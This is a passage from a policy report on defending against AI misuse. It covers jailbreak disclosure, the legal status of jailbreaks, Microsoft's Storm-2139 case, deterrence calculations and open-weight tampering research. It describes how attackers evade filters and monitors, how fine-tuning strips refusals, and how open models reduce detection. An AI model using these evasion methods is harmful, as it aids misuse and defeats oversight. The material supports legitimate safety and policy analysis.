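Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current arrangements protect companies' reputations more than the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. The companies grade the severity of each report by rules that participants can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several AI companies, and says that even his organisation has no guarantee that they will act on what it finds.

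Confidentiality can leave the public less safe when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports the jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the others, so their customers can keep using it after the first company has fixed it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

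A provider can keep its safeguards secret and still have them tested by giving vetted testers private access. Before Fable 5's release, the US and UK governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. But the US government learned of Amazon's narrower bypass within three days of the release, so private testing beforehand doesn't remove the need for reports afterwards.

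Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and says it will share its fixes for significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them. This would answer part of the objection, because someone outside the company could discover that a secret defence was weak. But the public may still hear the results only from the company. Anthropic, for instance, reported that government testers considered both the old and new Fable 5 safeguards extraordinarily strong.

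Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful answers and complete jailbreak prompts confidential, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. They also want an independent body to receive reports, warn every affected company and publish the number, severity and repair times of each model's jailbreaks. The repair times would help outsiders estimate L in the break-even model but reveal very little about how to build a jailbreak.

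## Whether law deters attackers

A banned attacker may be able to open another account, but a court judgment or criminal record stays with the person, whatever name they use next. Law can therefore deter attackers even where accounts are easy to replace, but only if someone can trace the account to a person and a law forbids what that person did. The second condition can be hard to meet, because many jailbreaks consist of a paying customer entering text through the interface provided for it.

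### Which laws a jailbreak breaks

The terms of use are the easiest legal tool to apply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies whose terms prohibited jailbreaks. A provider can sue a customer for breaking its terms even if nobody stole anything. But courts in contract cases generally award compensation only for losses that the breach caused, and a customer who extracts one forbidden answer may cost the provider very little, since any harm falls mostly on other people.

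Violating computer-misuse law can lead to prison. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who obtains information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar conclude in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that someone with no right to use a model, such as a person with a stolen key, is clearly liable, but that the law is far less certain for a customer who jailbreaks a model through their own account.

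The uncertainty comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police officer who searched a police database to sell what he found. The Court held that people break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to reach. A language model has no obvious off-limits areas.

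Albert and colleagues found that the decision supports two readings. Under the first, a user breaks the law only by entering a forbidden area, and a jailbreaker never leaves the prompt box. They compare the jailbreaker to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Under the second, obtaining off-limits information is enough, so getting past a safety filter could be a crime. They consider the second reading plausible but not certain.

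In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that a model's restrictions are a gate and that deliberately bypassing them is access without authorisation. He concedes a difficulty raised by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued about older systems that bypassing code should be a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". If courts applied that test to jailbreaks, the law might give the least protection to the providers whose models are easiest to break. FAR.AI's researchers broke Grok 4.5 for $58, so its safeguards seem closer to a speed bump.

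Other parts of the CFAA require damage to a computer, and courts have generally not counted the disclosure of information as damage. A ban might still help the provider's case, because a banned user has a weaker claim to be authorised. But a court would have to decide whether a new account under a false name gave the user new permission.

The CFAA fits even less well when the attacker never contacts the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a victim's AI system reads and follows them. Albert and colleagues point out that the person who accesses the computer is then an innocent user who doesn't know about the instructions. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, also argues that gaps in cybercrime law leave such attacks uncovered.

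Prosecutors can avoid these puzzles by charging the crime that the jailbreak helped someone commit. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster jailbroke a model to commit it, and the provider's logs become evidence. The penalties can also be much heavier. But this approach usually requires the person to have committed, attempted or conspired in some other crime, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak whose answer nobody uses. Some content, especially images, is an exception because generating it can itself be illegal.

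### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen keys from several customers and built software that let other people use the keys without writing code. The software also reported when Microsoft's filters rejected a request, which Microsoft says helped the group learn how to evade them. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

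Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website important to the defendants' operation. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators of the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them.

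On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

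The complaint makes seven claims, none for breach of contract, which makes sense because the defendants allegedly used other people's accounts. Microsoft does claim breach of contract in the case described in internetcases' *Computer Crime*, where it accuses people of opening more than 580 fraudulent accounts to obtain certificates that make malware look trustworthy.

The CFAA claim against Storm-2139 relies on the stolen keys, so it wouldn't settle whether a customer's jailbreak is a crime. A claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, comes closer. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the defendants bypassed the filters to reach parts of its software they couldn't otherwise access. It asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which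 comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million at the minimum count. If a court accepted this theory without the stolen keys, an ordinary jailbreak could become very expensive. But a jailbreaker usually wants the model's answer, and it is a stretch to say that the answer gives them access to the filter's code.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and strongly deterred its members. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. People in the group's channels also posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs. These reactions show the lawsuit worried people, but Microsoft doesn't report the number of attempted attacks before and after it, so the evidence for deterrence is anecdotal.

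Microsoft also disrupted the group with an ordinary technical measure, cancelling and replacing the stolen keys about three months before it sued. According to the complaint, the group would otherwise have kept using them beyond September 2024. The lawsuit seems to have contributed more by taking down the website and identifying people. Microsoft says its first filing helped it learn more about how the group operated, and it credits both legal discovery and its own investigation for the names.

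Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's legal actions up to June 2026, mentions no arrest or judgment in the Storm-2139 case. There may still have been one, but the list does mention arrests and prison sentences in other cases.

### Arrests and lawsuits in related cases

In September 2025, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing passwords and had added an AI-powered product. Arrests followed in Nigeria that December. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of Fake ONNX, another group that sold such kits, to two to three years in prison. The sentences show that a group outside the US can face punishment if its own government prosecutes, although the Egyptian case wasn't about AI.

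RedVDS rented disposable virtual computers to fraudsters for as little as $24 a month, and its customers often used them alongside generative AI. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* reports that Microsoft went to a British court because a British company hosted the service. It was Microsoft's first civil action outside the US. Microsoft didn't need to know who the operators were to shut down their sites, and it said the seizure would help identify them.

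Microsoft used the same approach against Storm-2139. A court can take away a website even when it can't arrest the owner, and Microsoft argued in its complaint that the Virginia court had authority over defendants abroad partly because they chose web addresses whose registries are in Virginia and sent images through a computer there.

RaccoonO365 and RedVDS were fraud services, so neither case tested whether jailbreaking is illegal. An older case on Microsoft's list involved Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure, together with AI-based detection, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. It doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and sign-ups may have fallen because a large supplier was gone rather than because anyone feared being caught.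 Removing a supplier of fake accounts still helps a provider that depends on bans, even if it deters no one.

### The expected penalty

The usual way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the size of a penalty by the chance of receiving it. For someone who misuses a hosted model, that chance has two parts:

expected penalty = d · r · F

Here d is the chance that the provider detects the misuse, r is the chance that the authorities or a court then identify and punish the attacker, and F is the size of the penalty. The table takes d from Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation, in which monitors detect 99.4 percent of attackers who send 100 harmful requests. It sets F at the equivalent of a $50,000 loss to the attacker. That figure and the values of r are invented.

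| Attacker | Chance of punishment once detected (r) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic customer with a verified identity | 20% | $9,940 |
| Domestic user with a false name | 2% | $994 |
| Person in a country that does not cooperate | 0.01% | $5 |
| Hacker working for a foreign government | 0% | $0 |

If a replacement account costs $50, the person in the uncooperative country loses more from the ban than from the law. A penalty ten times larger would raise their expected cost from the law only to about $50. For the domestic user with a false name, an identity check that raised r to 20 percent would have the same effect as a penalty ten times larger. A provider therefore gains more from the law if it knows who its customers are.

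Government hackers such as the GTG-1002 group have little to fear from a US indictment unless they travel abroad, and their own government may reward them for the work. In the Storm-2139 case, the person in Illinois was probably much easier to prosecute than the one in Iran, even if they had done the same things.

The formula also overstates how much the law deters people planning the worst crimes. Someone preparing a mass killing already risks life in prison, and a few more years for misusing a computer would be unlikely to deter them. Police can still stop someone the law doesn't deter if the provider reports them early enough. Early arrest might be easier if the jailbreak were itself a crime, which is the strongest practical argument for Kilovaty's reading.

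Attackers also act on the risk they perceive. Few will know the real value of r, so publicity about one case can deter people the authorities would never have found. Microsoft said it wanted to set a precedent by unmasking the members of Storm-2139. The deterrent effect would probably fade if years passed and no one heard of a conviction.

### The people easiest to deter

Even a small expected penalty can deter people who test models in good faith. They often publish under their own names, so nobody has to detect or trace them, and they may earn nothing from the work. A researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of losing a $50,000 lawsuit faces an expected cost of $500, which may be more than the experiment is worth to them.

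Good intentions are not a reliable defence. According to Albert and colleagues, a person who intentionally gains access without authorisation is liable under the CFAA even if they wanted to help. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI told a court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using "deceptive prompts".

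Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. One was an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without giving a reason, and replacing the accounts took money and effort. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

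The paper describes researchers who chose less dangerous problems to study, delayed their work or shared findings only with close contacts. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama were popular partly because nobody could close the researcher's account. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who gave up the idea of testing, so it can't show how much research the threats prevented.

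A provider that scares off testers with the threat of legal action also weakens its own defences. It needs reports of jailbreaks to fix the weaknesses they exploit, and attackers who expect no punishment will keep looking for jailbreaks after the testers have stopped.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

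In early 2024, several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this most needed to change, because a promise that the company can withdraw at will gives a researcher little protection. After reading an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope somewhat unclear. Anthropic's 2026 programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 goes further by letting researchers publish at an agreed time.

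A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Some tests, such as checking whether a model will produce illegal images, may themselves be crimes. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, criminal safe harbours, which might need new legislation.

The legal safe harbour would protect only people who followed its rules, and a court would judge afterwards whether they had. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it for fraud would have no protection. It is therefore a fairly weak objection that attackers would claim to be researchers, as the GTG-1002 hackers did when they told Claude they worked for security firms.

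The other promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The objection is stronger here because the provider has to decide whether to let suspicious requests continue before it knows how the person will use the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack relied on accounts that were exempt from bans, and an attacker with the same exemption could practise just as freely.

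Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways round this. Universities and nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own keys, so the provider could trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Alternatively, the provider could keep its bans but offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Vetting gives attackers fewer opportunities, but the organisations would have good reason to turn away people they don't know. An independent researcher such as log4j, whom OpenAI banned by mistake, would probably benefit more from the appeals process.

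## What remains once model weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) permanently gives up most of the controls a provider has. For example, nobody can suspend someone who runs the model, whether they are a researcher or an attacker.

### What each lever can still do

A person who runs a downloaded model sends nothing to its developer, so the developer has no log of failed attempts to use for stateful monitoring. The developer can publish classifier safeguards alongside the model, but users can leave them switched off. There are no accounts to ban, and an identity check at the download page works only until one person shares a copy. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one keeps working. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent,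 since people can pass copies on and run them where nobody can monitor them.

The size of the largest models preserves a little indirect control. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which could keep logs and ban customers. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which might use that agreement to demand safeguards. But the requirement doesn't cover internal use, and an attacker can rent bare machines instead of a hosted model. The hardware barrier also falls quickly. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate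 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year or less.

The law still applies to the user, because fraud and hacking are crimes whichever model someone uses. But the police no longer have the provider's records or reports, and the remaining evidence may be on a computer that the suspect can wipe. In the earlier formula for the expected penalty, the chance that the provider detects the misuse drops to zero, so deterrence depends on someone else noticing the crime, which may come too late for an attack with a biological weapon. Computer-misuse laws that might cover a jailbreak of a hosted model would rarely apply to changing a model on one's own computer, because that involves no access to anyone else's.

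Training is therefore the only technical defence left, and the developer has to finish it before release. The developer is in much the same position as people who defended image classifiers, since the attacker can adapt to the finished defence and test attacks on a private copy. The position is worse in one respect, because the attacker can change the model as well as the input.

### When someone steals the weights

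A thief who copies a hosted model's weights escapes the same controls, but the provider keeps them over its ordinary customers. The harm may also be limited to fewer people, since a government that stole a model might keep it secret, though it would also be among the attackers best able to use it. The law is clearer on theft than on jailbreaking, because breaking into a company's servers is plainly a crime.

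A stolen model may be more dangerous than one its developer meant to publish. A developer planning a release can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and test what happens when someone tampers with it. The provider of a hosted model may have relied on classifiers and customer vetting instead. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions because it vets the organisations that use it, and a thief would get those answers without being vetted. Theft also brings none of the benefits of open release, because outside researchers and defenders don't get a copy. If the provider doesn't notice the theft, it can't warn them.

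### Refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training offers very little protection once model weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the model's parameters. In the paper's own experiments, 10,000 steps on a mid-sized model took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, so 300 steps would take about half an hour at that speed.

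One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour and leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a virus still contains what it learned about the virus, and further training can bring it back, even if the person doing the training doesn't intend to. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

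Many attackers don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because other people have already published versions of popular models without them. Some models refuse little to begin with. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its 2026 tests of hacking ability in two leading Chinese open models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data without most of the biology text that could help with weapons.

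The training-data filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A gentler version sent some of them to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

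The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, against 25 percent for random choice, so they first removed questions that a model could answer by such guesswork. On a harder version, in which the model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

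O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge. Training models on false biology worked no better than filtering alone and often raised their scores on the test.

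This is a strong result compared with earlier defences, but the attack needed only two chips for 17 hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. A state or a large criminal group could spend thousands of times as much, although retraining a larger model would also cost more. Collecting the missing text may be harder for an attacker than paying for the retraining, because recognising and gathering the right papers takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

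Filtering also does little if the user supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The paper seems too reassuring when it argues that a model adds little if a search tool can find the dangerous information, since a person could find it too. GAO reports that chatbots greatly sped up its investigators' planning even though the information was not new. Filtering is weaker because a model can still use information it looks up, but this could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could leave dangerous biology out of its main model and give approved customers a database to consult, which might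 achieve much of what Redwood Research wanted from a separate biology model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing knowledge explains the resistance. They retrained the published *Deep Ignorance* models for fewer than 300 steps, after which a filtered model scored 69.3 percent on the questions used in retraining and an unfiltered one scored 68.9 percent. On questions held back from retraining, the filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent, but the margins of error overlap. These results make the ten-thousand-step figure a poor guarantee, and Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically that removing information can't by itself ensure slow relearning. Such short runs can't show that filtering is useless, however, and they don't change the finding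 that filtered models initially lack the filtered knowledge.

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and got a model that was also very good at finding security flaws.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist later fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the parameters to make that fine-tuning less effective. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. In earlier tests, it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's ordinary writing worse.

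Newer versions have not solved the problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR, SEAM and several other defences. The paper notes that TAR and SEAM assume an attacker has to add a harmful ability by fine-tuning. If the model already has the ability but refuses to use it, the attacker may have easier options. Adding a further layer of training to TAR did make it more robust than the alternatives.

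Researchers test their defences against different attacks and score them differently, so it is hard to say how much protection remains. *TamperBench* (2026) puts 21 open models through the same nine kinds of tampering to make the results comparable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that the defences now available "typically fail" when tested against everything an attacker could do to the weights. It therefore recommends that developers measure, before release, how dangerous a model becomes after it is deliberately retrained to cause harm.

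### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical experts and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

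Extra training improved gpt-oss considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still scored lower than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on all but one of the company's tests, and on that one it led by a single point. On tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra training made little difference in hacking, and no version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

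OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal safety group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss. The company also found that another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

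Their results on filtering are less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing nearly everything on a subject, since a model may learn the same fact from the remaining half.

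The reassuring result on hacking soon became outdated. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and newer models are better at long tasks of all kinds. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British institute and its American counterpart on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

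### How open models weaken hosted ones

An open model can affect the security of a hosted model even though the two share no code. In the simplest case, an attacker uses the open model instead and never contacts the hosted provider. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions research by the security company Dream that found open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

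Substitutes can also be cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the least capable of the three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Attackers can also use an open model as a surrogate, practicing on it before they attack the hosted model. The provider then sees few of the failed attempts that make attackers easiest to catch. But a surrogate helps only to the extent that it resembles the target, as Fenaux and colleagues found with image classifiers. No open model includes the private classifiers around Claude or GPT-5, and AISI's automated attack on those classifiers had to query the real systems. Practicing on a surrogate therefore probably helps attackers more with a model's own refusals than with the safeguards around it.

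An attacker can also use an open model as an unrestricted helper, as in the decomposition experiments. A stronger helper than the weak models in those experiments can do more of the work itself and so needs fewer answers from the hosted model. Suppose a project takes 100 harmful answers, an open model can supply a share s of them, and the provider's monitors catch 5 percent of the requests that remain. The chance of catching the attacker is then

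1 − 0.95^(100(1 − s))

| Share of answers from the open model (s) | Requests left for the hosted model | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 92% |
| 80% | 20 | 64% |
| 95% | 5 | 23% |

With only five requests, the monitors would have to catch each one 64 percent of the time to restore the original 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one. They might catch more than 5 percent, because the remaining requests would be the hardest and perhaps the most obviously suspicious. But a better open model from another company can make the provider's safeguards less effective, even if the safeguards don't change.

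### Copying a hosted model's abilities

Competitors can also use a hosted model to help them catch up, by training their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, can pass on the hosted model's abilities without its safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's answers to train Kimi K3.

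The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may have limited what Moonshot could copy from Claude. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76 percent with their outer safeguards switched off. On average, they gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so anyone training on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill.

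If this is right, classifiers on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous abilities and also prevent direct misuse. But nobody has tested the idea, and it assumes that Kratsios's accusation is true. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack. Even if the classifiers did limit Kimi K3's hacking ability, another developer can train that ability directly. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

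### How long a hosted model's advantage lasts

A provider's safeguards can keep attackers from using an ability only until an open model has it too. Researchers estimate how long that takes by measuring how much earlier a hosted model reached a leading open model's score.

| Date of estimate | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
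| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend, because the tests differ. AISI's own measurements suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed, from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months more recently. The newer range comes mainly from GLM-5.2. On short tasks, it did as well as a hosted model released four months earlier, but on long attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

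CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a four-month-old model in hacking, but to a six-month-old model in overall ability. Epoch AI's May estimate averaged over the leading open models since January, so it may differ from the figure for any one of them.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for them. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. The essay notes that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly.

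If the 6-to-7-month lag held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model would match its hacking ability around March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability it saw from two hosted models in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 had reached only about the level of early 2026.

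AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the strongest hosted models before attackers have an equally capable model without restrictions. Six months is a short time for this, since the Pixel phones in *Aftershock* typically took about that long to receive fixes that already existed.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of restraint argue that a developer should withhold or at least delay a dangerous model, because a mistake can't be undone. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that attackers adapt faster than their victims. A ransomware gang can change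 its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk from hacking and gave selected security partners controlled access. By the end of September, anyone could download the model. A delay of under two months would give defenders some warning, but many organisations need longer than that to install fixes.

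Supporters of open release say defenders need these models too, and point to Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 against the July break-in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. Organisations can also run open models without sending out private data, and some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

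In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that openness lets many more people find weaknesses and that a ban would drive innovation overseas. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes a political argument that open models help prevent a few companies from holding too much power. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, treating government restriction as a greater risk than the models.

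Companies on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many firms build models, while the measures that Anthropic's chief executive prefers, such as chip controls and mandatory testing, favour companies that already have computing power. The chief executive rejects a ban on open models. OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation as ordinary practice, although it had accused DeepSeek of violating OpenAI's terms by distilling its models.

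Much of the disagreement about risk depends on what people compare a new model with. If similar open models already exist, one more adds little danger, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, no single increase seems large, yet the last model is 63 percent more dangerous than the one that preceded all ten. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and said developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. Their argument that a release adds little risk is strongest for a model that trails existing open ones and weakest for the first open model with a dangerous ability.

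Governments have limited power over models that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House prefers banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. A ban might keep law-abiding American companies from using a model, but it would not remove the copies that attackers already have.

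Limits on American developers would also do little about future releases from China, which now produces most of the leading open models. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both in the same speech.
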